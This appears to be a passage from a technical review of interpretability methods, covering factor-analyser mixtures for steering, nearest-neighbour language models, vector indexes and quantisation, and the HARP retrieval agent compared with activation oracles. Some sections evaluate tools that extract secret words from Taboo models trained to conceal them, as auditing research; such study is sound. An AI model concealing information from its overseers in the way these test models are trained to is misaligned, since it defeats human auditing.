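A smaller trial, which the researchers ran to choose between the two ways of intervening, suggests a smaller gain. They tested 100 means and 100 features at Gemma's layer 18. With the better method for each, the mixture averaged 0.24 and the SAE 0.195, with standard deviations of about 0.2. A gap of that size could be due to chance. The descriptions of the means and features also came from different procedures, and a mean or feature with an inaccurate description scores badly regardless of its effect on the model.

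The most important missing comparison is with k-means. The steering test ignores the loadings, and the means started out as k-means centroids, so ordinary centroids might steer just as well. If they did, the steering result would support clustering in general but provide no evidence for local directions.

An independent benchmark supports the same conclusion for one model. In *MAxBench*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) tested concepts with many members, such as animals, countries and days of the week. They trained new mixtures with 9,000 regions and, for each concept, picked the region most responsible for its examples. They then drew random points from that region and moved activations towards them. A language model judged whether the resulting texts were on topic, fluent and responsive to the instruction, and whether together they covered the concept widely. The combined score again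 runs from 0 to 2.

On the small model Gemma-3-1B, the mixture averaged 1.40 and SAE features 0.99, but a single factor analyser fitted to examples of the concept reached 1.58. Points scattered at random in all directions around the average of those examples scored 1.39, so the right centre was enough to match the mixture. Scattering points worked much worse on the three larger models, which suggests that directions matter more there.

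The mixture did much worse than SAE features for days of the week on Llama-3.1-8B, scoring 0.32 against 1.40, although it beat them on the other three models. This may be because Appapogu and colleagues used a single region per concept. If Llama's activations for the days are spread over several neighbouring regions, as Shafran and colleagues found for emotions, one region would produce only part of the week.

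### Choices behind the results

Shafran and colleagues use a rank of ten in every region as a cautious guess at the local intrinsic dimension, although a region for one word probably varies in fewer ways than a region for all of medicine. For the multiple-choice task, they needed ranks of 25 or 50. Ghahramani and Hinton suggest choosing the rank and the number of regions by how probable held-out data is under the model. In *Variational Inference for Bayesian Mixtures of Factor Analysers*, Ghahramani and Beal infer both, including a separate rank for each region.

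Increasing the number of regions from 1,000 to 8,000 clearly lowers the reconstruction error, and going to 32,000 lowers it a little more, but steering doesn't improve consistently. The extra regions may mostly divide broad topics into narrower ones that are just as easy to describe.

Starting the means at k-means centroids gave a better fit than starting them at random activations or at random positions. Random positions worked worst, taking 38,880 training steps instead of 28,008 and leaving the means bunched together. This comparison does not measure whether two runs find the same regions, a test that SAEs and exemplar dictionaries only partly pass.

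The Gaussian assumption is harder to defend. A forum post, *Activation Magnitudes Matter On Their Own*, reports that transformer activations have heavier tails than a Gaussian, so extreme values are more common. A mixture can fit a heavy tail by placing a wide region around a narrow one, but two regions would then describe a single group.

Responsibilities are also far too close to 0 or 1 in high dimensions. Suppose two regions fit an activation almost equally well, and the average squared error per entry, relative to the noise, is 1.00 in one and 1.01 in the other. Over 4,096 entries the difference adds up to 41, which makes the better region e^20.5, or about 800 million, times as likely. This would be justified if the noise in each entry were independent, as the model assumes, but ten loadings are unlikely to capture every correlation. As a result, the "soft" assignment nearly always gives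 almost all the responsibility to one region, even when the activation is near a border.

An unfamiliar activation can also be assigned to a region with near certainty, because responsibilities always add up to 1. In the example with two long clusters, the point (0, 100) is far from both, yet the upper region's responsibility for it is practically 1. Shafran and colleagues warn about such cases and note that the reconstruction error will be high. A monitor could use that error, or the density p(x), as a warning score, but they did not test either for this purpose.

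Unlike exemplar regions, the mixture can represent a weaker property, such as grammatical form, as a direction within each region, so the property doesn't need regions of its own. But each region's directions are learned separately. If 5,000 regions each had a direction for the past tense, nothing in the model would link them, and a search for all past-tense activations would first have to find and match all 5,000. An SAE can in principle use one past-tense feature for the whole space. *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Fel, Kowal and Byun) applies a related method to image networks, which also breaks activations into multidimensional subspaces instead of single directions. The paper reports that most of the concepts found there need more than one dimension.

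## Compressing and searching millions of stored activations

Cluster numbers and local directions replace each activation with a summary. The alternative is to keep every activation and make the search fast. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019) did this in *Generalization through Memorization*, storing 103 million activations and searching them every time their language model predicted a word.

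### A language model with a lookup table

They started with a model of 247 million weights, trained on 103 million tokens of Wikipedia. They ran the training text through it once more and stored each token with an activation of 1,024 numbers from the last layer, computed from the text before that token.

To predict a token in new text, they found the 1,024 stored activations nearest to the current one. Each neighbour at squared distance d votes for its own next token with weight e^(−d), and dividing by the total weight turns the votes into probabilities. The final prediction mixes these with the model's own:

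p = λ p_neighbours + (1 − λ) p_model,

where λ = 0.25 worked best. Suppose two neighbours at squared distance 1 were followed by "Paris" and one at squared distance 2 by "Rome". The neighbours then give "Paris" a probability of 0.84. If the model alone gives it 0.20, the mixture gives it 0.36.

The lookup lowered the model's perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12. A perplexity of 16 means the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely words. Adding a lookup of recent words from the same document lowered perplexity to 15.79, a record at the time. The method helped most with rare patterns such as names and facts.

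The advantage shrank as models improved. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) reports a gain of 3.41 points for a model with 82 million weights but only 0.80 for one with 774 million. *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning* (Geng, Zhao and Rush, 2024) found that lookup helps with tasks that depend on memory but not with those that require combining several facts, even when the search returns exactly the right entries. Searching at every token is also slow, and *Mixture-of-Memories* (2026) replaces the search with a small network trained to imitate its corrections. The original method is now used mainly as a research tool. For example, *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap* (2026) uses it to test whether memory of specific examples helps with the grammar of rare words.

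### Why trees end up searching everything

A k-d tree splits the stored vectors at the median of one coordinate, splits each half at the median of another, and continues until each part holds only a few vectors. A search first goes down to the part containing the query and finds a candidate there. It then works back up, and at each split it can skip the other side only if the border lies farther from the query than the best candidate so far.

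In many dimensions, the border is almost never far enough from the query for the search to skip a side. If 3,584 independent coordinates each have a standard deviation of 1, two random vectors lie about 85 apart. Even if the nearest neighbour is only half as far away, the search can skip a side only when the query lies more than 42 standard deviations from the border in a single coordinate, so it visits nearly every part. The tree also uses little of the available information, because 25 splits are enough to separate 26 million vectors and any one path therefore uses at most 25 of the 3,584 coordinates. *Modular and Efficient Approximate Nearest Neighbors Search with Vectorium and kANNolo* (Martinico, Nardini and colleagues, 2026) notes that such trees either slow down towards the speed of a plain scan or need a lot of extra memory.

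### Clusters first, then their members

An inverted-file index (IVF) divides the vectors into clusters with k-means and keeps a list of the members of each. A search compares the query with all the centroids, picks the nearest few, and scans only their lists. With n vectors in L clusters of equal size, searching P of them takes

L + P × n / L

comparisons. Khandelwal and colleagues used 4,096 clusters and searched 32, which comes to about 809,000 comparisons instead of 103 million.

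For 26 million vectors and P = 32, the formula reaches its lowest value, about 58,000, at roughly 29,000 clusters. But adding clusters makes each one smaller, so searching 32 of them covers less of the space and misses neighbours just across the border in unsearched clusters. In practice, P therefore has to rise with the number of clusters.

### Product quantisation by hand

The index reduces the number of comparisons but not the size of the vectors. Product quantisation cuts every vector into parts and runs k-means separately on each part, which gives each part its own codebook. A stored vector then consists of one number per part, which identifies an entry in that part's codebook.

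For example, vectors of four numbers can be split into two pairs, with a codebook of four entries for each pair. For the query (1, 0, 4, 2), the search first computes the squared distance from (1, 0) to each entry in the first codebook and from (4, 2) to each entry in the second.

| Entry | First codebook | Squared distance from (1, 0) | Second codebook | Squared distance from (4, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
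| 0 | (0, 0) | 1 | (1, 1) | 10 |
| 1 | (4, 0) | 9 | (5, 1) | 2 |
| 2 | (0, 4) | 17 | (1, 5) | 18 |
| 3 | (4, 4) | 25 | (5, 5) | 10 |

After that, estimating the distance to any stored vector takes two lookups and one addition.

| Stored vector | Code | Estimated squared distance | True squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = (1, 1, 5, 2) | 0, 1 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 2 |
| B = (3, 0, 4, 1) | 1, 1 | 9 + 2 = 11 | 5 |
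| C = (−1, 1, 6, 1) | 0, 1 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 10 |

A and C have the same code, so the search cannot distinguish them and ranks C ahead of B, although B is closer. A common remedy is to retrieve more results than needed and rerank them using the original vectors.

A typical 64-byte code has 64 parts, each with a codebook of 256 entries. For a 3,584-dimensional activation, each byte encodes 56 numbers. The distance table has 16,384 entries, and computing the distance to each stored vector takes 64 lookups instead of 3,584 multiplications.

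Khandelwal and colleagues also compressed each activation to 64 bytes, which reduced the store from 211 gigabytes (at two bytes per number) to 6.6 gigabytes. Lookup lowered the model's perplexity on validation text from 17.96 to 16.5 when it used distances to the compressed activations, and to 16.06 when it used squared distances to the originals. The compressed version thus kept about three quarters of the gain, although squaring the distances may account for some of the difference.

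The table below applies the same arithmetic to 26 million activations of 3,584 numbers each, the size of the database that Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) built for an interpretability agent in *Retrieval is Enough*.

| Storage format | Bytes per activation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 4 bytes per number | 14,336 | 373 GB |
| 2 bytes per number | 7,168 | 186 GB |
| 4 bits per number | 1,792 | 47 GB |
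| 1 bit per number | 448 | 12 GB |
| 64-byte product code | 64 | 1.7 GB |

### Graphs in memory and on disk

Graph indexes link each stored vector to a few dozen others. A search starts at one vector, compares the query with each vector linked to it, moves to the closest, and repeats. The search can get stuck at a vector whose linked vectors are all farther from the query, so it keeps a list of the best candidates and explores from several of them.

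The most widely used version is HNSW (Hierarchical Navigable Small World). Its bottom level contains every vector, and each higher level contains a random sample of the level below. The search begins at the sparse top level, where links span long distances, and moves down as it gets closer to the query. If each level holds a sixteenth of the vectors in the one below, an index of 26 million vectors has only about 25 at the fifth level above the bottom. Finding every vector's exact neighbours would take 3 × 10^14 distance calculations, so HNSW also builds its neighbour lists approximately.

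The graph's links also take up memory. With 32 four-byte links per vector, they add 3.3 gigabytes, twice as much as the 64-byte codes. HNSW normally keeps the full vectors in memory too, which would take 186 gigabytes here. DiskANN instead stores the graph and the full vectors on a solid-state drive. It uses compressed codes in memory to decide which vectors to read, so a single ordinary server can search the whole collection.

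### Recall and speed

The usual measure of accuracy is recall, the share of the returned vectors that are among the true nearest. If a search for the 100 nearest activations returns 93 of them and seven others, its recall is 93 per cent. Searching more clusters or keeping a longer list of candidates raises recall but takes more time.

*VIBE* (Jääsaari, Hyvönen and colleagues, 2025) compared 22 indexes on text and image embeddings, mostly with 512 to 2,048 dimensions. On 769,382 news texts, each embedded as 1,024 numbers, the fastest index answered about 4,000 queries per second on one processor core at 90 per cent recall. A plain scan would need 788 million multiplications per query. At 95 per cent recall, a graph index was the fastest on all eleven ordinary data sets, and tree and hashing indexes were much slower. Graph indexes generally took longer to build than cluster indexes.

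All the fastest indexes used some form of compression. Martinico and colleagues searched a graph and then rescored the candidates more precisely. At 99 per cent accuracy, their method was 2.5 to 3.3 times as fast as a standard HNSW library, and its index was half the size.

Compression sometimes helps less in high dimensions. A faster form of product quantisation has only 16 entries per codebook, so each lookup table fits in a processor register. *KScaNN* (2025) measured its effect on the speed of an inverted-file index at 99 per cent recall. Speed rose from 18,000 to 212,000 queries per second on image descriptors with 96 dimensions, but only from 40,000 to 56,000 on another collection with 960.

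An index with high average recall can still do poorly on some queries. When Jääsaari and colleagues set the index Glass to average at least 90 per cent recall on academic abstracts, it found nearly all the neighbours for the 100 easiest queries but only 81 per cent for the hardest. The hardest queries were those whose neighbours were barely closer to the query than the average vector was, which is the loss of contrast that Beyer and colleagues described.

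The results were much worse when the queries came from a different distribution than the stored vectors. Jääsaari and colleagues tested this with vectors from two language models, in which each attention head compares a "query" vector with the "key" vectors of earlier tokens. Queries and keys are distributed differently because the model computes them with different weights. Glass and the standard HNSW library did not reach 50 per cent recall at any setting, while indexes adapted to a sample of the queries did much better. Searching for similar activations within a single layer should avoid most of this problem, but a constructed query, such as the difference between two activations, may not resemble anything in the database.

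Low recall does not always matter. If the true tenth neighbour lies at distance 1.000 and the search returns a vector at 1.001 instead, the result counts as a miss, although the two vectors may be equally informative. *ANN Search* (2026) therefore proposes using the ratio between the distances of the returned vectors and those of the true neighbours. All five indexes it tested reached a given score more easily on this measure than on recall. The distance ratio is probably the better guide when someone is reading examples to learn what an activation means, but recall is better for finding every copy of a rare pattern.

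### Quantisers with guarantees

Product quantisation has to learn its codebooks from a sample and doesn't guarantee a limit on its error. *TurboQuant* (Zandieh, Daliri and colleagues, 2025) avoids both problems. It scales each vector to length one, stores the original length separately, and applies the same random rotation to every vector. After the rotation, each of a vector's d coordinates approximately follows a normal distribution with variance 1/d and is almost independent of the others, whatever the original vector was. The same fixed codebook can therefore quantise every coordinate separately.

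With b bits per number, the expected squared error is at most (√3π/2)/4^b, or about 2.7/4^b, for any vector of length one. Zandieh and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee less than 1/4^b. A second version estimates dot products correctly on average. It compresses the vector in the same way with b − 1 bits per number, then uses the last bit to encode the remaining error. The table applies their formulas to vectors of length one with 3,584 dimensions.

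| Bits per number | Squared error | Lower limit for any method | Typical error in a cosine, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.021 |
| 2 | 0.117 | 0.063 | 0.013 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.016 | 0.007 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

The second version matters for monitors that compare scores with a fixed threshold. At one bit, the first version makes dot products about 36 per cent too small on average. This hardly changes which stored vector ranks first, because all the scores shrink by a similar proportion, but it would shift every score relative to the threshold.

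The lower limit also shows how much a 64-byte code depends on structure in the data. Such a code has one seventh of a bit per number, so it must lose at least 4^(−1/7), or 82 per cent, of the squared length of vectors pointing in random directions. Learned codebooks can lose less on activations because activations form groups and vary mostly in a few directions. TurboQuant's fixed codebook does not use this structure.

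Researchers dispute whether TurboQuant is better than its rivals. One rival, RaBitQ, also rotates vectors at random. It then keeps one bit per dimension and two extra numbers, which are enough for an unbiased estimate of distance (*SAQ*, 2025). Zandieh and colleagues report that TurboQuant had higher recall than RaBitQ and product quantisation on 100,000 text embeddings with up to 3,072 dimensions. TurboQuant compressed the largest embeddings in 0.002 seconds and RaBitQ took more than an hour, but RaBitQ ran on a CPU and TurboQuant's tests used a GPU. RaBitQ's first author, Gao, objects in *TurboQuant and RaBitQ* to the TurboQuant paper's description of RaBitQ and to its theoretical and experimental comparisons.

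*VQ-bench* (Padaki, Ingber and Liberty, 2026) tested 14 quantisers on five collections of embeddings. The most consistent were EDEN, a 2022 method that had already combined a random rotation with a fixed codebook, and an extended version of RaBitQ that uses several bits per number. TurboQuant and product quantisation did well but not as well. The ranking depends partly on the measure, since *Block-Sphere Vector Quantization* (2026) calculates that TurboQuant and EDEN both reconstruct vectors more accurately than RaBitQ at one to four bits.

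### Small components and large errors

An index that works well for search can still poorly preserve what a model represents, because a meaningful property may account for very little of an activation. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that, in five of nine tasks, the direction separating true statements from false ones accounted for only about 0.5 to 1.1 per cent of the variance. TurboQuant's error at two bits per number is 11.7 per cent of a vector's squared length, at least ten times as much.

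That comparison is too pessimistic because the random rotation spreads the error over all 3,584 dimensions, so on average only about 0.003 per cent falls along any one direction. A probe could still read the truth direction easily.

Product quantisation gives no such protection, because k-means fits its codebook to the largest differences. Suppose one part of a vector has two numbers. The first is spread evenly from −10 to 10, and the second is either −1 or 1 and shows whether a statement is true. With four entries, k-means does best by dividing the first number's range into four intervals, which gives a mean squared error of 3.1. Using two intervals and keeping the second number exact would give 8.3. All four entries therefore have a second number of about zero, so the code doesn't record whether the statement is true.

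Dropping dimensions can do even more damage. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) found that two of GPT-2's 768 dimensions hold 90 per cent of the variance after an early layer. Keeping only the top eight preserved about 95 per cent of the variance but raised perplexity to 3,441. In *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026), the eight directions with the most variance affected the output a fifth as much as eight random ones.

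Yeung (2026), in *How Small Can We Go?*, measured how compressing stored activations affects interpretability. Yeung trained sparse autoencoders on original and compressed versions of the same 20 million GPT-2 activations, then counted how many of the original features reappeared after compression. A feature counted as reappearing if it had a correlation above 0.9, on the same text, with some feature of the autoencoder trained on compressed activations.

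| Change to the training run | Features found again |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| One number in a million changed by the smallest possible step | 70.5% |
| 2 bytes per number instead of 4 | 60.6% |
| 4 bits per number, after rescaling each dimension | 38.0% |
| A new random seed, with the original data | 23.0% |
| 4 bits per number, with one scale per activation | 15.6% |
| Fewer dimensions, by PCA | 7.8% |
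| Fewer dimensions, by random projection | 2.8% |

The percentages mean little on their own, as the second row shows. SAE training is so sensitive that a tiny change loses 30 per cent of the features, though most of those have only shifted slightly. Yeung therefore compares the effect of each format with the effect of changing the random seed. By that standard, four bits are acceptable if each dimension is first rescaled to the same spread.

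Without rescaling, a few very large entries badly distort the compressed activation. If the largest entry of an activation is 700 and the scale has seven steps on each side of zero, each step is 100, and every entry with magnitude below 50 becomes zero. The same 4-bit format also did worse than a new seed on Pythia-1.4B, a larger model. Results from probes and steering were mostly consistent with these findings.

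An existing SAE is much less sensitive to compression. When Yeung applied the original SAE to compressed activations, at least 99.9 per cent of its features kept a correlation above 0.9 at both two bytes and six bits per number. The same was true at four bits if the 16 dimensions with the largest values stayed at two bytes. These formats all store far more data than a 64-byte product code, so the results provide little evidence about compression that strong.

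Rounding seems to damage weak features the most. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, rounded the weights of Gemma-2-2B instead of its stored activations and applied an existing SAE. At six bits, 92 per cent of the features in the quarter with the highest peak activations survived, compared with 5 per cent in the lowest quarter. At seven bits, 19 per cent of the features had degraded, even though perplexity improved slightly.

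A database can avoid most of this damage by using compressed codes only to find candidates and keeping the originals on disk for probes, averages and SAEs. The originals for 26 million activations take up 186 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary drive. But re-ranking the candidates with the originals cannot recover a neighbour that the compressed search never returned. Even an exact search tends to miss properties that have little effect on distance, as exemplar regions do.

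## An agent that searches a database of activations

A search returns stored activations and the texts they came from, but someone still has to work out what those texts have in common. Balasubramanian and Feizi built their database of 26 million activations for HARP (Hypothesis-driven Agentic Retrieval and Probing), a system in which a language model does this. The model searches the database, guesses what an unknown activation represents, and tests the guess with another search.

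Interpreting an activation by looking at its neighbours is an older idea. *An Intrinsic Nearest Neighbor Analysis of Neural Machine Translation Architectures* (2019) listed the ten nearest neighbours of each word's hidden state in translation models. *Mechanistic interpretability through clustering* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposed the method for interpreting activations without splitting them into features. The reader picks an activation, finds the stored ones closest to it by Euclidean distance, and looks for what their inputs share. The post demonstrated this on a transformer trained to add four-digit numbers, where neighbouring activations revealed separate steps for choosing the digits and handling the carry.

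*LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) used nearest neighbours to study models that turn patches of an image into vectors and process them like tokens. It compared these vectors with text activations from nearly 3 million image captions. The vector for one patch of a clock tower, for example, was close to the activation for "clocks" in a caption about a stone tower. On average across 15 models, GPT-5 judged that at least one of the five nearest words described the patch for 68 per cent of patches. Two older methods, which use only the model's fixed vocabulary vectors, scored 24 and 32 per cent. In a test on three models, 1 per cent of the stored activations did almost as well as all of them (67 against 72 per cent), so a small collection can be enough to name everyday objects.

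### Preparing the database

Balasubramanian and Feizi ran about 3,900 documents from The Pile through Gemma-2-9B. For every token, they saved the residual stream at one layer, usually 31 or 32, and a short piece of the surrounding text with the token marked. A different model or layer needs its own database.

*From Associations to Activations* (2026) notes that the nearest neighbours of a raw activation are often uninformative because shared directions can dominate the similarity. HARP therefore centres every activation by subtracting a mean estimated from 2 million activations. Centred activations still differ greatly in a few generic ways that have little to do with content, so HARP also removes the top ten principal components from every query.

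Suppose each activation has two entries, the first reflecting something generic and the second reflecting the topic. The query is (6, 2), and the database holds (7, −2), which is about the opposite topic, and (3, 3), which is about the right one. The dot products are 38 and 24, so the wrong activation ranks first. Removing the generic direction from the query changes it to (0, 2), and the scores become −4 and 6. The stored activations don't need to change, because an entry that is zero in the query adds nothing to the dot product.

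This means the search ignores anything in those ten directions. If code and prose differ mainly along one of them, the search will largely miss that difference. HARP also ranks neighbours by dot product rather than cosine. Balasubramanian and Feizi treat the two as equivalent because activations have roughly equal lengths. Where lengths differ, longer activations have an advantage in the ranking.

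The last step filters out results whose marked token is punctuation, a digit or one of a few very common words, such as "the" and "she". Without this filter, the marked token may be a comma in all of the top ten results.

The paper is unclear about which kind of index HARP searches. It names DiskANN, which searches a graph, but the settings it gives, nlist = 1,024 and nprobe = 10, normally belong to an inverted-file index, where they are the number of clusters and the number of clusters to search. With those settings, an inverted-file index would compare each query with about 255,000 vectors, or 1 per cent of the database. The paper gives no recall figure for either kind of index. Recall could be poor, because HARP often searches with constructed vectors that don't resemble any stored activation.

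### Retrieve, name, remove, repeat

The agent is GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial language model. It has no access to the text that produced the target activation. It can search the database, run its own sentences through Gemma to get new activations, and do simple arithmetic on vectors. For each task, it gets written instructions on how to combine these tools.

To find the main concepts in an activation, the agent retrieves about ten neighbours and looks for a theme in their texts, such as music. It averages the activations that fit the theme and scales the result to length one, which gives a direction u. It can also subtract the average of some activations that don't fit. Then it removes the direction from the target a:

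a′ = a − (a · u) u.

It searches again with a′, and if music no longer appears in the results, it accepts the concept and looks for the next one.

For example, suppose the target is (4, 3, 2). The search finds two texts about music, whose activations are (3, 5, 0) and (3, 3, 0). Their average is (3, 4, 0), which has length 5, so u = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The dot product of the target with u is 2.4 + 2.4 = 4.8, and subtracting 4.8u = (2.88, 3.84, 0) from the target leaves (1.12, −0.84, 2).

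| Stored activation | Subject of its text | Score in the first search | Score in the second search |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 5, 0) | Music | 27 | −0.84 |
| (3, 3, 0) | Music | 21 | 0.84 |
| (0, 1, 4) | Record charts | 11 | 7.16 |

The second search ranks the charts first. Some music content remains, however, because the two music activations point in slightly different directions, which leaves components of 1.12 and −0.84 in the plane they span. If a theme keeps coming back, the agent can collect 15 to 25 matching activations and remove their top three to five principal components together. Here, removing the whole plane would leave (0, 0, 2).

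The agent always starts from the original target and removes all the accepted directions at once. Removing overlapping directions one after another would put part of the first one back. For example, if the target is (1, 1) and the directions are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), removing the first leaves (0, 1), but then removing the second leaves (−0.48, 0.36), whose first entry is no longer zero.

In one of Balasubramanian and Feizi's examples, the agent found these concepts in an activation: song content, artists, charts and radio, visuals, and production credits. A user can inspect the texts and the direction behind each concept, which is an advantage over a tool that only gives an answer. But the second search is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because the instructions require the agent to return a fixed number of concepts and to accept a best effort when a concept repeatedly fails the check.

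### Activation oracles

HARP's main rival is the activation oracle, a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the model they want to study. They give it a question, such as whether a text is positive, along with a placeholder token for each activation. After the copy's second layer, they add the activation v to the vector h at its placeholder:

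h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖.

If h is (3, 4) and v is (0, 20), the result is (3, 4) + (0, 5) = (3, 9). The added part always has the same length as h, so the oracle receives the direction of the activation v but not its length.

The training set has about a million examples. In 600,000 of them, the oracle predicts the words just before or after the activations. Another 336,000 are yes-or-no questions about properties such as sentiment, tense or truth, and 64,000 are questions about the instructions the model was following. Training an oracle for Gemma-2-9B took 12 hours on one GPU.

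Karvonen and colleagues tested whether oracles can find information that is not in the prompt. On Taboo models, their oracle found the secret word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. They also trained models on invented biographies of 100 people, then gave the oracle activations from a prompt that contained only a person's name. For the open models, it correctly answered about 14 per cent of questions about facts such as the person's favourite food, compared with about 5 per cent for an untrained copy.

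Oracles often give vague or wrong answers. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) reports that 49 per cent of answers about a model's reasoning were generic, such as that the model was uncertain about its calculations. For a problem about arranging plates, the oracle's answer was that the model was considering arrangements of the letters in "BANANA".

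Sampling several answers and keeping only those that agree makes the remaining answers more accurate. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) found hidden words 46.6 per cent of the time without a filter. When they required at least eight of ten samples to agree, 94.3 per cent of the remaining answers were right, but only 19.4 per cent of the cases remained, so the filter discarded more than half of the correct answers. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) uses the same kind of agreement to estimate how confident an oracle should be.

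### Bills and Wikipedia passages

To test concept discovery, Balasubramanian and Feizi took 200 summaries of US Congressional bills and 200 short Wikipedia passages. They averaged the activations of all the tokens in each passage, then used HARP, an oracle and an SAE to each list the five main concepts in the average. GPT-5-mini scored how important each concept was to the passage and how well the five covered it. It also compared the lists with concepts people wrote for the same passages.

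HARP did best on both collections, whichever reference GPT-5-mini used. Balasubramanian and Feizi report a gain in coverage of 1.6 to 1.9 times. The oracle did worse partly because of repetition, since 24 per cent of its later concepts for bills and 31 per cent for Wikipedia nearly duplicated earlier ones. The figure was around 10 per cent or less for HARP and the SAE.

However, the scoring may have favoured HARP. GPT-5-mini scores the concepts under instructions to give generic ones a low score, and one example of a generic concept is "references to legislative actions". Automatic descriptions of SAE features are often phrased this way. HARP's agent is given sample concepts such as "Law and Crime" and "Castles" and asked for similar ones. Some of HARP's lead over the SAE could therefore come from better wording.

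HARP did badly on the bills at first because the database had so few legal texts that no stored activation near a bill matched its subject. Balasubramanian and Feizi added a small set of legal documents, none from the test, and performance recovered. Adding documents is much easier than retraining an SAE or an oracle, which is the best practical argument for keeping a database.

It also makes the comparison on bills uneven, because HARP received extra material after failing and the competing methods did not. The researchers could recognize the failure only because they knew what the bills were about. A search returns ten neighbours however distant they are, so someone investigating an unknown activation might get five plausible concepts from irrelevant texts. It would help to warn the user when even the nearest neighbour is unusually far away.

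### Named concepts and hidden words

The other tests involve either a concept named in advance or a secret that a model has learned to keep. The table gives the AUROC for detecting concepts and the share of correct answers for the secrets.

| Test | HARP | Oracle | SAE | Database searches by HARP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten named concepts | 0.892 | 0.877 | 0.704 | None |
| The same, against hard negatives only | 0.856 | 0.756 | 0.693 | None |
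| Hidden word | 73% | 80% | 51% | One per guess |
| Assumed gender of the user | 94% | 91% | 72% | None |

The ten concepts come from AxBench. For each one, the agent writes 25 pairs of sentences that differ only in the concept, runs them through Gemma, and subtracts one average activation from the other to get a direction. A text's score is the highest dot product between this direction and the activation of any of its tokens. This is an ordinary linear probe with training sentences written by a language model. It works well, but its results provide no evidence about retrieval.

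With only ten concepts, a lead of 0.015 over the oracle could easily be chance. Balasubramanian and Feizi state that all their effects are significant, but they show no error bars. The lead of 0.10 on hard negatives (texts on a related subject that avoid the concept) is more impressive. But there are only 48 of these texts, about five per concept, so a single text can change a concept's score considerably.

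They also tried steering with directions for the same ten concepts. GPT-5-mini rated the resulting texts from 0 to 2 for relevance to the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. At the best steering strength for each concept, the harmonic mean of the three ratings averaged 0.20 for HARP and 0.02 for the SAE, both poor results. HARP's directions often introduced the concept, with an average concept relevance of 0.78, but at high strengths the text became incoherent.

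The hidden-word test used 20 Taboo models and ten prompts such as "Hint me". HARP took the activation at the marker that opens the model's turn, searched the database once and guessed a word from the ten texts it found. A guess also counted as correct if GPT-5-nano judged it closely related to the hidden word, such as "music" for "song". The abstract lists secrets among the tasks where HARP outperforms oracles, but here the oracle did better by 7 points. That gap is small for 20 words, so it is fairer to call the two close. One search still did remarkably well, given that neither the prompt nor the database contains anything about the model's training.

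For the gender test, HARP again built a probe from pairs of sentences. It applied the probe to the difference between the fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's, so an investigator would need both models.

### The choice of rivals

Several of these comparisons understate what the rivals can do. In the detection test, HARP and the SAE got their scores from the token that responded most strongly. The oracle received one average over the whole reply, which may weaken the signal of a concept that appears on only a few tokens. Bauer and colleagues found that receiving a single activation can seriously limit an oracle. When they asked one why a model was about to change its mind, its answers scored 1.26 out of 5 when it received only the last activation and 2.10 when it received the last 50.

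The oracle also read layer 31 of 42, about three quarters of the way through. Karvonen and colleagues found that their oracles did better on secrets when they read from the halfway point. Reading from there might have widened the oracle's lead on hidden words.

For the SAE, Balasubramanian and Feizi used only the feature whose description had supplied the concept. When Wu, Arora and colleagues ran AxBench on a smaller Gemma model, features chosen this way did much worse than the best features chosen with labelled texts. Counting words did better than either, so a test of this kind should include word counts.

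In concept discovery, HARP could take up to 25 steps, while the language model that read the SAE's features had to answer from a single list. Giving the same agent an SAE or an oracle as one of its tools would separate the effect of retrieval from the effect of working in multiple steps.

Trained tools have also improved. Bauer and colleagues raised their oracle's score on a new set of tests from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance, mainly by using better training questions and activations from several layers. The oracle in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reads every layer. Natural language autoencoders train one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Chen (2026) reports in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that standard training makes the descriptions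 more useful for predicting behaviour but also adds more unsupported details. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) also found, in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, that long training can hurt some of the abilities an auditor needs. HARP's tests include none of these newer tools.

### Are trained tools lossy databases?

Balasubramanian and Feizi describe SAEs and oracles as lossy databases, in which training compresses a collection of activations and texts into a dictionary or a set of weights. Recovering what the compression loses requires retraining the tool. HARP keeps the original activations and texts and does about as well, so they conclude that current trained tools add little to what a search of the data they were trained on could find.

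Only the concept discovery and hidden word tests bear on this claim, because the probes in the other tests don't use the database. And HARP searched a sample of The Pile, not the oracle's training data. Similar scores don't show that two methods work the same way. A more direct test would remove a subject from both the oracle's training data and the database. If the oracle is a compressed database, its answers on that subject should get worse by about as much as HARP's.

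Another weakness of concept discovery as evidence is that a tool could solve it just by recovering the words of the passage. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) makes this objection to earlier tests of tools that describe activations. It trains a model to reconstruct the input text from activations, then asks an ordinary language model questions about the reconstruction. If this method does as well as the tool, the tool's answers need not contain anything beyond the text. A test that can be solved from the text alone can't show whether training reveals something deeper. Balasubramanian and Feizi themselves call for more demanding benchmarks.

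Some existing tests of oracles do this, and the results partly support the claim. Jakkli and colleagues gave a model puzzles with or without a vital piece of information and took activations from identical words in both versions. The oracle gave the same verdict on whether information was missing in 53 of 54 cases. When they asked the oracle which number a model was about to produce, it kept answering 10 or 12, even when the right answer was −8,369.

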